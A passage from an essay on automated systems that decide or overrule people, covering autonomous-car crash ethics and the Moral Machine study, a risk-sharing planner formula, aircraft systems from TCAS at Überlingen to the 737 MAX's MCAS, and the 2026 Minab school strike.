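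The commission also held that nobody can standardise a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and a judge decides culpability afterwards, based on the circumstances. The commission reasoned that a programmer would have to turn such judgements into a general rule before any accident happened.

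The commission forbade software to offset victims against one another, yet it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions look hard to reconcile. The commission defended holding both by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so vaccination is in everyone's interest. Similarly, a rule that minimises casualties is in the interest even of the people it later harms, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

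The condition that a rule reduce everyone's risk equally is hard to meet. A rule that favours the larger group probably does not meet it, because such a rule helps people who travel in groups more than those who usually walk alone. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them.

The commission's rules do not settle the hillside case either. It refused to oblige car users to sacrifice their own lives for others, but it also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. If the children count as uninvolved, the first principle protects the person in the car and the second protects the children, and the software must still take some action.

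Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021, when it opened regular traffic to driverless vehicles within approved operating areas. As Hölzer sets them out, the act makes three demands of a vehicle's accident-avoidance system:

1. Its purpose must be to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm is unavoidable, it must take account of the importance of what is at stake, and human life comes first.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

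These three demands include no rule about how to weigh the number of people at risk, or about whether the passenger or the pedestrian comes first. A manufacturer can meet them all with a car that slightly favours its occupants or one that slightly favours cyclists.

### Forty million answers

Researchers led from the MIT Media Lab instead asked the public. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game that opened in June 2016. Users saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. A session had 13 such choices.

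The software varied nine factors at once: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected people's decisions, averaged over the others. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

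Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points. Users only weakly preferred keeping the car on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers. Nearly half a million users also answered questions about themselves, and differences in sex, age, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

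Preferences differed more between countries. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. A "Western" cluster contained North America and much of Europe, an "Eastern" one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a "Southern" one consisted mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where users also strongly preferred to spare women. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, users distinguished more between characters of high and low status.

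These are correlations among people who chose to play a game, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating them as decisive. The game also removed all uncertainty, since users knew exactly who each character was and who would die. Still, the researchers think a government that adopts Germany's ban on considering age must explain its decision and prepare for a backlash when a car kills a child, because the ban conflicts with one of the strongest preferences they found.

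### What people choose when they can refuse

The game gave its users no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They surveyed samples of about 1,200 people each in the United States and Britain, chosen to resemble the population. Half answered forced choices like those in the game and gave similar answers. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it.

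Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made users choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argue that the same reasoning applies to age, sex and status.

In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's question included the word "kill", while the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option also mentioned killing. In that study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, although large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7).

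The reply also drew on unpublished data. After playing, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders to state how much each factor should count, and could choose equality by setting a slider to the middle. They mostly chose equality for sex, fitness and status, but still favoured the young, the larger group and people who crossed legally. This evidence is weaker than the number of users suggests, because each slider began near the preference that the researchers had estimated from the user's earlier forced choices, which may have influenced the result.

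The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that most people want to save the larger number, and neither found much explicit support for saving people because they are women, fit or rich. They disagree mainly about age, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred treating people of different ages equally under both wordings, so the predicted backlash against the German rule is less certain than it seemed in 2018.

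"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. A car could treat two groups equally by ignoring who they are and braking in its lane, by choosing at random, or by protecting the larger group. Someone who chooses equal treatment rules out a kind of discrimination but doesn't tell an engineer which of these methods to use.

### The car people praise and the car they would buy

Three members of the Moral Machine team, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, had already found a different problem with asking the public. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports their six experiments about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people. According to ZDNet Korea's summary, participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that would protect its occupants. They also opposed a law requiring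 such cars and said it would make them less likely to buy one.

This is a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised total deaths, but each buyer is better off with a car that protects its own occupants. Manufacturers can therefore expect to sell more cars by making them protect their occupants first. A law requiring cars to minimise total deaths could solve the problem in theory, but if it put buyers off, people would go on driving themselves. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury record suggests, the delay could lead to more deaths than the law prevented.

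The experiments measured what people said about imaginary purchases. A robotaxi passenger buys a ride and may know nothing about the software's priorities, so consumer resistance may be weaker than the answers suggest. But the company still has a reason to protect its paying passengers ahead of a cyclist, who is not its customer.

### The objection that dilemmas are rare

Many engineers regard these cases as a distraction. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but writes as a doctoral researcher, points out that current sensors cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always count the people ahead. The outcome of swerving is also uncertain, because the road surface may be bad, the car may roll over, or another driver may react unpredictably.

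A United Nations regulation for cars that keep themselves in lane already limits evasive action. The car may swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone else in its path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in every crash scenario. He adds that most real dilemmas would arise because somebody had broken a traffic rule, and that resolving them by endangering people who obeyed the rules is ethically questionable.

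Braking by default is attractive because it requires no judgment about who people are. But it protects people in the next lane by putting those ahead in more danger, so it also distributes risk, as Uber's braking rule in Tempe did.

Awad and colleagues reply that a rule is necessary however rare dilemmas are, because somebody has to decide beforehand what the car does in one. They are right, but that doesn't mean the rule deserves most of the attention. Long before a crash, a car chooses how fast to pass a school and how much room to give a cyclist. Each choice slightly raises one person's risk and lowers another's, and a fleet makes such choices constantly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) accordingly treats the dilemma as an extreme case of managing risk, so engineers have to decide how much risk to assign to whom.

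### A formula for sharing risk

Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and gives every road user a risk on each path. Risk, *R*, is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, *H*, that it would do to that person. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and the planner estimates it from the masses, speeds and angle of the collision, using American crash records. It ignores age and sex. It first sets aside any path on which the risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, unless no other path is available. It then adds up a cost for each remaining path and takes the cheapest. The part of the cost that concerns risk is:

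*J* = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × (worst harm)^γ − *w*₁ × responsibility

The terms have the following meanings:

- Average risk is the sum of everyone's *R* divided by the number of people. Minimising it is the utilitarian aim.
- Inequality is the average difference in *R* between each pair of people.
- Worst harm is the largest *H* that anyone would suffer on that path, however unlikely the collision. It follows John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. The exponent γ is at least 1, and a larger γ shrinks the term.
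- Responsibility is the sum of each person's *R* multiplied by a fraction for how far that person is responsible for the danger. It makes the car count such a person's risk for less.

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. Comfort and speed have separate costs.

Suppose an automated car with one passenger is passing a cyclist in a cycle lane on its right while another car, carrying only its driver, approaches on the left. The automated car can keep to the right or left edge of its lane, at the same speed either way. The figures below are invented, and the collision probabilities are far higher than in normal driving to make them easier to read.

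| | Right edge, near the cyclist | Left edge, near the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Possible collision | 1 in 100, with the cyclist | 1 in 100, with the oncoming car |
| Harm if it happens | 0.5 to the cyclist | 0.4 to each car's occupant |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.004 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.005 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.004 |
| Average risk | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| Inequality | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |
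| Worst harm, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total cost, equal weights, γ = 1 | 0.505 | 0.405 |
| Total cost, equal weights, γ = 12 | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |

Minimising average risk favours the right edge, where one person bears a risk of 0.005, over the left, where two people bear 0.004 each. Minimising inequality favours the left edge, where the differences between people are smaller. The worst-off principle also favours the left, since 0.4 is less than 0.5.

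With all weights set to 1 and γ at 1, the car keeps left, away from the cyclist. This result depends almost entirely on the worst-off term, which leaves out the 1 in 100 chance and is therefore a hundred times larger than the risks. Geisslinger and colleagues added γ to correct for this. At γ = 12 the term is nearly zero, and the car moves right, towards the cyclist. If the designers then assign each motorist a small responsibility of 0.1, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road, the risks to the two motorists count for slightly less and the car moves left again.

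So the cyclist's safety depends on an exponent and a fraction that few people would recognise as moral choices. Geisslinger and colleagues say the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus, perhaps varying by country. They used equal weights only to test the method.

The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The car's own risk was similar under both, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk under the ethical planner. The simulated crashes gave weaker support for the ethical planner, since there were few of them and the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners. The researchers left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

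Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view, although the same manoeuvre can carry different risks for different people. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may calculate that it has enough room, while the other driver cannot tell what it will do. The researchers built a planner that also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's next move, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios.

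A car that balanced its own risk against everybody else's took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than a selfish car and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A car that considered only other people performed worst overall, because it put itself in so much danger. In one scenario the selfish car turned left at a junction ahead of traffic, while the balanced one waited.

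These results make Bonnefon's dilemma less severe but do not remove it. A passenger who would refuse a car that might drive off a cliff could plausibly accept a slightly higher share of a small risk. But the passenger may never learn about the extra risk, so nobody may have consciously accepted it, even if people would find it acceptable. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that balancing these interests now falls mainly to the car's designer.

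### Whose decision the rule is

People do not give up moral authority merely by setting a rule in advance. They can debate, publish and change a rule, which they cannot do with a driver's reflex. The occupant does lose some authority, because someone else now decides whether the car risks the occupant's life. The commission was right to take that loss seriously. Occupants do not clearly lose any authority over the children's lives, since nobody gave drivers that authority.

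Deciding in advance also means people can't respond to the particular case. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. A witness would not treat her like a careless pedestrian, but the planner may assign both the same responsibility. Consulting people beforehand can't fix this, which is a reason to keep the responsibility term small.

This authority is only partly public. Germany's parliament made the decisions that most people can understand, to put life before property and to ignore personal characteristics, but it left the weights to manufacturers. The commission had gone further, asking for programming guidance that is as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. Without such a review, a person still chooses how close a car passes to a cyclist, but that person works for the company that sells the car and has no duty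 to explain the choice to the cyclist.

The commission placed accountability on manufacturers and operators, though it compared them to airbag makers. A death caused by an airbag is a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk. On Kiener's view of answerability, a car company in that position would still owe a bereaved family an explanation of the weights it used, which it can give only if it chose them deliberately and kept a record.

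Children, foreign visitors, and people in countries that import cars designed to another country's consensus have no vote on these rules. A poll does not solve this. The Moral Machine's users were mostly people with internet access and an interest in the technology, and its three clusters suggest that any single worldwide setting would contradict many people's preferences. A ban on weighing people by age or status protects those without a vote better than a poll does, because it does not depend on what a majority prefers.

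As in the vaccination argument, people who had no say in a rule can reasonably be asked to accept it if it lowers their own risk compared with sharing the road with human drivers. The German requirement of a positive balance of risks does not guarantee that, because a fleet could meet it while making cyclists slightly less safe.

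## Aircraft systems that overrule people

For more than thirty years, pilots have flown under rules that bind the person at the controls. In some situations, a machine's instruction outranks a human controller's. In others, the machine takes control from the pilot for a few seconds. Most of this software applies fixed rules to sensor readings and does not learn, but it produces the hardest cases for the view that a person must always have the last word, because the person's decision has sometimes been the source of the danger.

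### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner was flying west at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying north at the same height. Germany had delegated control of that airspace to Switzerland, where one controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic.

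Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Each unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate when each will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew when that moment is 48 seconds away, and at 35 seconds it gives an instruction. The two units coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS does not move the controls. Its designers assumed that pilots would act at once, without asking the controller, and be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds.

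The last 50 seconds went as follows, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb". A copilot points this out, and a colleague answers that the controller is guiding them down | TCAS: "descend". The captain starts down about two seconds later |
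| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic at two o'clock, which is the wrong side | |
| 13 | | The crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 5 | The copilot says again that it says "climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

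Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance, which told crews to obey TCAS.

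The aircraft would probably not have collided if both crews had followed the same rule, and sharing a rule mattered more than whether it was to obey TCAS or the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, so if both crews had obeyed only him, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

There was still a good reason to put the machine first. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, and he was walking between two radar screens ten feet apart to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Technicians had switched off the visual collision alert on his display for maintenance. The main telephone line was out too, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger called three times without getting through. The German investigators argued more generally that TCAS gives an instruction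 only when ordinary separation has failed, so by the time a crew hears it, somebody has probably already made a mistake.

A near-collision in Japan 17 months earlier had been a warning. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747's crew to climb, but they kept descending towards a DC-10 that was following its own TCAS instruction to descend. The 747's crew dived at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described several more cases of pilots who responded badly to TCAS and urged all crews to follow TCAS instructions. EUROCONTROL staff were still preparing the bulletin when the aircraft collided over Überlingen.

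In October 2002 the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules, to give TCAS priority over controllers. In March 2003 ICAO adopted stronger procedures, which took effect that November. Pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In 2008 engineers also revised the software so that it could reverse its instruction in more situations where two aircraft are chasing each other up or down, which can happen when one crew disobeys.

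BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, does not assign blame, because its only legal purpose is to prevent accidents. It finds that the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide was the most criticised party and accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide, so criminal law held the operator's managers responsible, which it had not done after the Tempe crash.

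### Fighter jets that take the controls

TCAS overrules a controller but leaves the flying to the pilots, while the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged jet into the ground. The pilot may have lost the sense of which way is up, stared at a target for too long, or fainted because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. Such crashes caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

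Earlier systems only sounded a warning. That cannot help a pilot who has fainted, and a disoriented pilot may respond by pulling the wrong way. Auto GCAS works in these steps:

1. The computer repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move together as the ground gets closer.
3. At the last moment when a recovery is still possible, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
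4. When the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, the system hands control back.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering, and a wrong manoeuvre near the ground could itself kill. The software therefore does nothing if it cannot verify its sensor readings, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions.

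To measure when the system would get in a pilot's way, the designers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. The engineers then set the system to act after the point at which a pilot would already have pulled up, but before it was too late to avoid a crash. So pilots effectively decided how close was too close, though test pilots made that decision for everyone who would fly the jet later.

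The team testing the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) at first let pilots override it at any time, because pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog as saying that the team changed this because, in tests, a 0.3-second push in the wrong direction lost the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. The system now locks out the pilot's rolling and turning commands during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds (8.6 kg) of force. Pilots can also switch the whole system off.

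This arrangement no longer treats a confused twitch of the hand as an instruction, but it still responds to a deliberate act. Tesla's rule that pressing the accelerator overrides Autopilot, which applied in the Key Largo crash, made no such distinction.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* credits it with saving three F-22s as well. These counts come from the manufacturer and the Air Force, and each depends on a judgment that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious, as with a student in Arizona whose F-16 was falling towards the ground. He came round during the recovery and pulled harder to help it. Air Combat Command also reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure.

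Taiwan has been flying F-16s without the ground-collision avoidance system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot fainted and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. A month later another pilot crashed into the sea. A former instructor, Huang Yang-te, warned against blaming the system's absence, because the system depends on the mission computer and cannot work if that fails.

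Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms did the most to win the pilots' trust. They also worry that a pilot who trusts the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the marks on the display to skim the ground. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, but the software doesn't enforce this.

### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

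When someone presses its button, or when it determines that the pilot can no longer fly, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself over the radio and lands. The FAA first certified it in May 2020. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but there was only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

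That activation came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reported that the emergency systems engaged automatically because of the thin air. Autoland then landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The Air Current noted that it broadcast all the way that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were awake.

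The pilots had decided to leave the system on. In a statement to AIN, the operator's chief executive said they did so because they were in cloud among mountains, ice was forming, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". They could not hand over the flying and still choose the airport, for example. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the operator as saying that the pilots were ready to take the controls back if anything went wrong.

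The pilots were on the loop throughout and chose to keep the machine in charge. That choice is disputed. A commenter on AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* accepted using the system as insurance against passing out but saw a moral hazard in pilots giving up their role too soon. The pilots' reasons partly address this concern, since a second failure could have left nobody able to fly. But one safe landing doesn't show whether they would have done worse by hand. The false broadcast was also a problem because it misinformed controllers about who was in charge.

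### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the tilt, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

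On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. In response, the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then gave the controls to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The previous evening, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

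Boeing and the FAA then told airlines to respond to such a fault by cutting that power and turning the stabiliser with a hand wheel. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power after a false reading set off MCAS. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

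Both crews formally had the final say, since they could correct the software and switch it off. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were sounding. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within a few seconds, though the studies of drivers taking over from automated cars would have cast doubt on this. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

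Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time they show too high an angle, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots must now train for the fault in a simulator.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the government. As with Cruise, the charge was about what employees had hidden from regulators, and no criminal court ruled on the design. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only person tried, a former chief technical pilot. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request.

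### What separates the good cases from the bad

| System | What it controls | What crews knew | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS in 2002 | Nothing; pilots carry out its instructions | Manuals contradicted one another | Ignore it |
| Auto GCAS | The whole aircraft, for seconds | Briefings, and a display of when it will act | Paddle switch or a firm push |
| Autoland | The whole flight until it has landed | That it was engaged and where it was going | Take back the controls |
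| MCAS as first sold | The stabiliser | Nothing about it in the manual | Cut the power and turn a stiff wheel by hand |

MCAS had a narrow task and a goal that every pilot shares, avoiding a stall, so those two conditions are not enough. They do make the other conditions easier to meet, because engineers can test one manoeuvre thoroughly and a pilot can learn what it looks like. Auto GCAS needs only one manoeuvre in a fighter, which climbs well, but similar software on slower aircraft has to choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. An experimental version for small aircraft has flown 53 test flights, and *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) argues that the FAA could certify one.

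It is also easier to agree on the goal for some tasks than for others. A pilot never has a reason to hit a mountain, but a pilot under fire may have a reason to accept some risk, for instance to protect another aircraft. In late 2025 an AI system on an experimental jet dodged a simulated missile for its test pilots, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Software that always dodges would overrule a pilot's decision to accept a risk as well as a pilot's mistake.

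Tests also have to cover the machine's own faults. The clearest difference between Auto GCAS and MCAS is that Auto GCAS does not intervene when its data is doubtful, while MCAS acted on one sensor even though the other disagreed. Doing nothing is a good default only when someone else can take over. In Tempe, the software paused braking for one second, which left Herzberg's safety to an operator who was looking at her phone.

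Crews' ability to overrule a system and their knowledge of what is happening depend on each other. The off switch on the 737 MAX helped only crews who could recognise the fault, and by the time the Ethiopian crew used it, their speed had made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. At Überlingen, ignoring TCAS was too easy, because it took no effort and the other crew could not know that the Tupolev's pilots had done so. One reason to give pilots less freedom to refuse TCAS than Auto GCAS is that ignoring TCAS defeats a manoeuvre another crew is relying on, while cancelling Auto GCAS mostly risks one aircraft.

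### Agreeing beforehand to be overruled

People can agree to a system that overrules them without giving up moral authority. A well-known example is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A sailor who untied him would be doing what he asked at that moment but defeating the decision he had made beforehand. Doctors use the term "Ulysses contract" for a similar arrangement, in which psychiatric patients ask, while well, for treatment they expect to refuse when ill.

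The fighter pilot's case is easier than that of Ulysses, who really does want to go to the Sirens while he hears them. A pilot who has fainted wants nothing at that moment, so the machine overrules no one. A disoriented pilot pushes the stick the wrong way, but only because of a false belief about where the ground is. The pilot still wants to live, and the machine's action fits that wish better than the pilot's own. In the language of meaningful human control, the machine tracks the pilot's reasons.

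Advance consent becomes harder to defend when people's values change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist but expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a document giving the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. If he asks her thirty years later to let him take the land back, it is not obvious whether she should follow his earlier wishes or his current ones. Aircraft systems avoid this problem because a pilot's values do not change in a few seconds, but a machine that held people to their choices for years would face it.

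Consent also requires knowing what one is agreeing to. Pilots could not consent to MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had not told them it existed. Pilots did take part in the decision about TCAS. According to the FAA, a representative of the American pilots' union told a congressional hearing in 1992 that pilots wanted a last-resort system to which they would respond "in a mandatory sense". The rule that followed Überlingen came close to what the union had asked for, though it also bound pilots elsewhere who had been trained to do the opposite.

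So consenting in advance can be an exercise of moral authority, and a better one than insisting on control in the last second. The people who consent still have to answer for their decisions. A pilot is responsible for leaving Autoland engaged, and an air force that fits Auto GCAS is responsible for how it tested the system. But the argument is limited, because people can agree to be overruled only about their own lives. An aircraft that steers away from the ground or from another aircraft seldom endangers anyone else, but a car that swerves may endanger a cyclist in the next lane, who has not agreed to this even if the car's owner has.

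## People who approve targets proposed by software

The people a missile kills never agreed to run that risk, so advance consent cannot justify letting software choose them. Armies that use software to find targets generally address this concern by requiring a person to approve each strike. (Weapons that fire without such approval raise a separate problem.) The approver formally has more power than a supervising driver, because nothing happens until the approver agrees. But the driver can see the road, while the approver usually sees a file about the target. If software assembled the file and put it in a queue of hundreds, the approver may have little to judge beyond whether the file looks complete.

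### A school on an old target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

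Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. Iranian authorities gave a total of 168 in the first days, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). *Iran* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites a figure of at least 175, which Iranian officials gave to the New York Times. In April the Minab prosecutor published a lower and more detailed count of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). These last two counts are the most detailed and differ by only one, so the earlier totals were probably too high.

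The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The main American intelligence database, which supplies the information for targeting, still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to that database.

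NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. They would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch already existed. Either the images were poor, the staff misread them, or one of the reports has a date wrong.

Other explanations fit the public evidence less well. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The UN investigators found no sign of military use at the school. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that they also concluded the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile.

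According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the investigators found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. However, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Planners may have had both pieces of information, but only the Pentagon's own report could settle this.

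American forces call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". It normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, which gives many people some chance to stop a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how these people usually check a fixed target. Public accounts of the Minab strike allow only a partial comparison with that process.

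| Check | What happened before the strike |
|---|---|
| Correcting the database | The analyst's 2019 remarks never reached it |
| Confirming the target 24 to 48 hours beforehand | Usual practice, but no public account shows whether anyone did it for the school |
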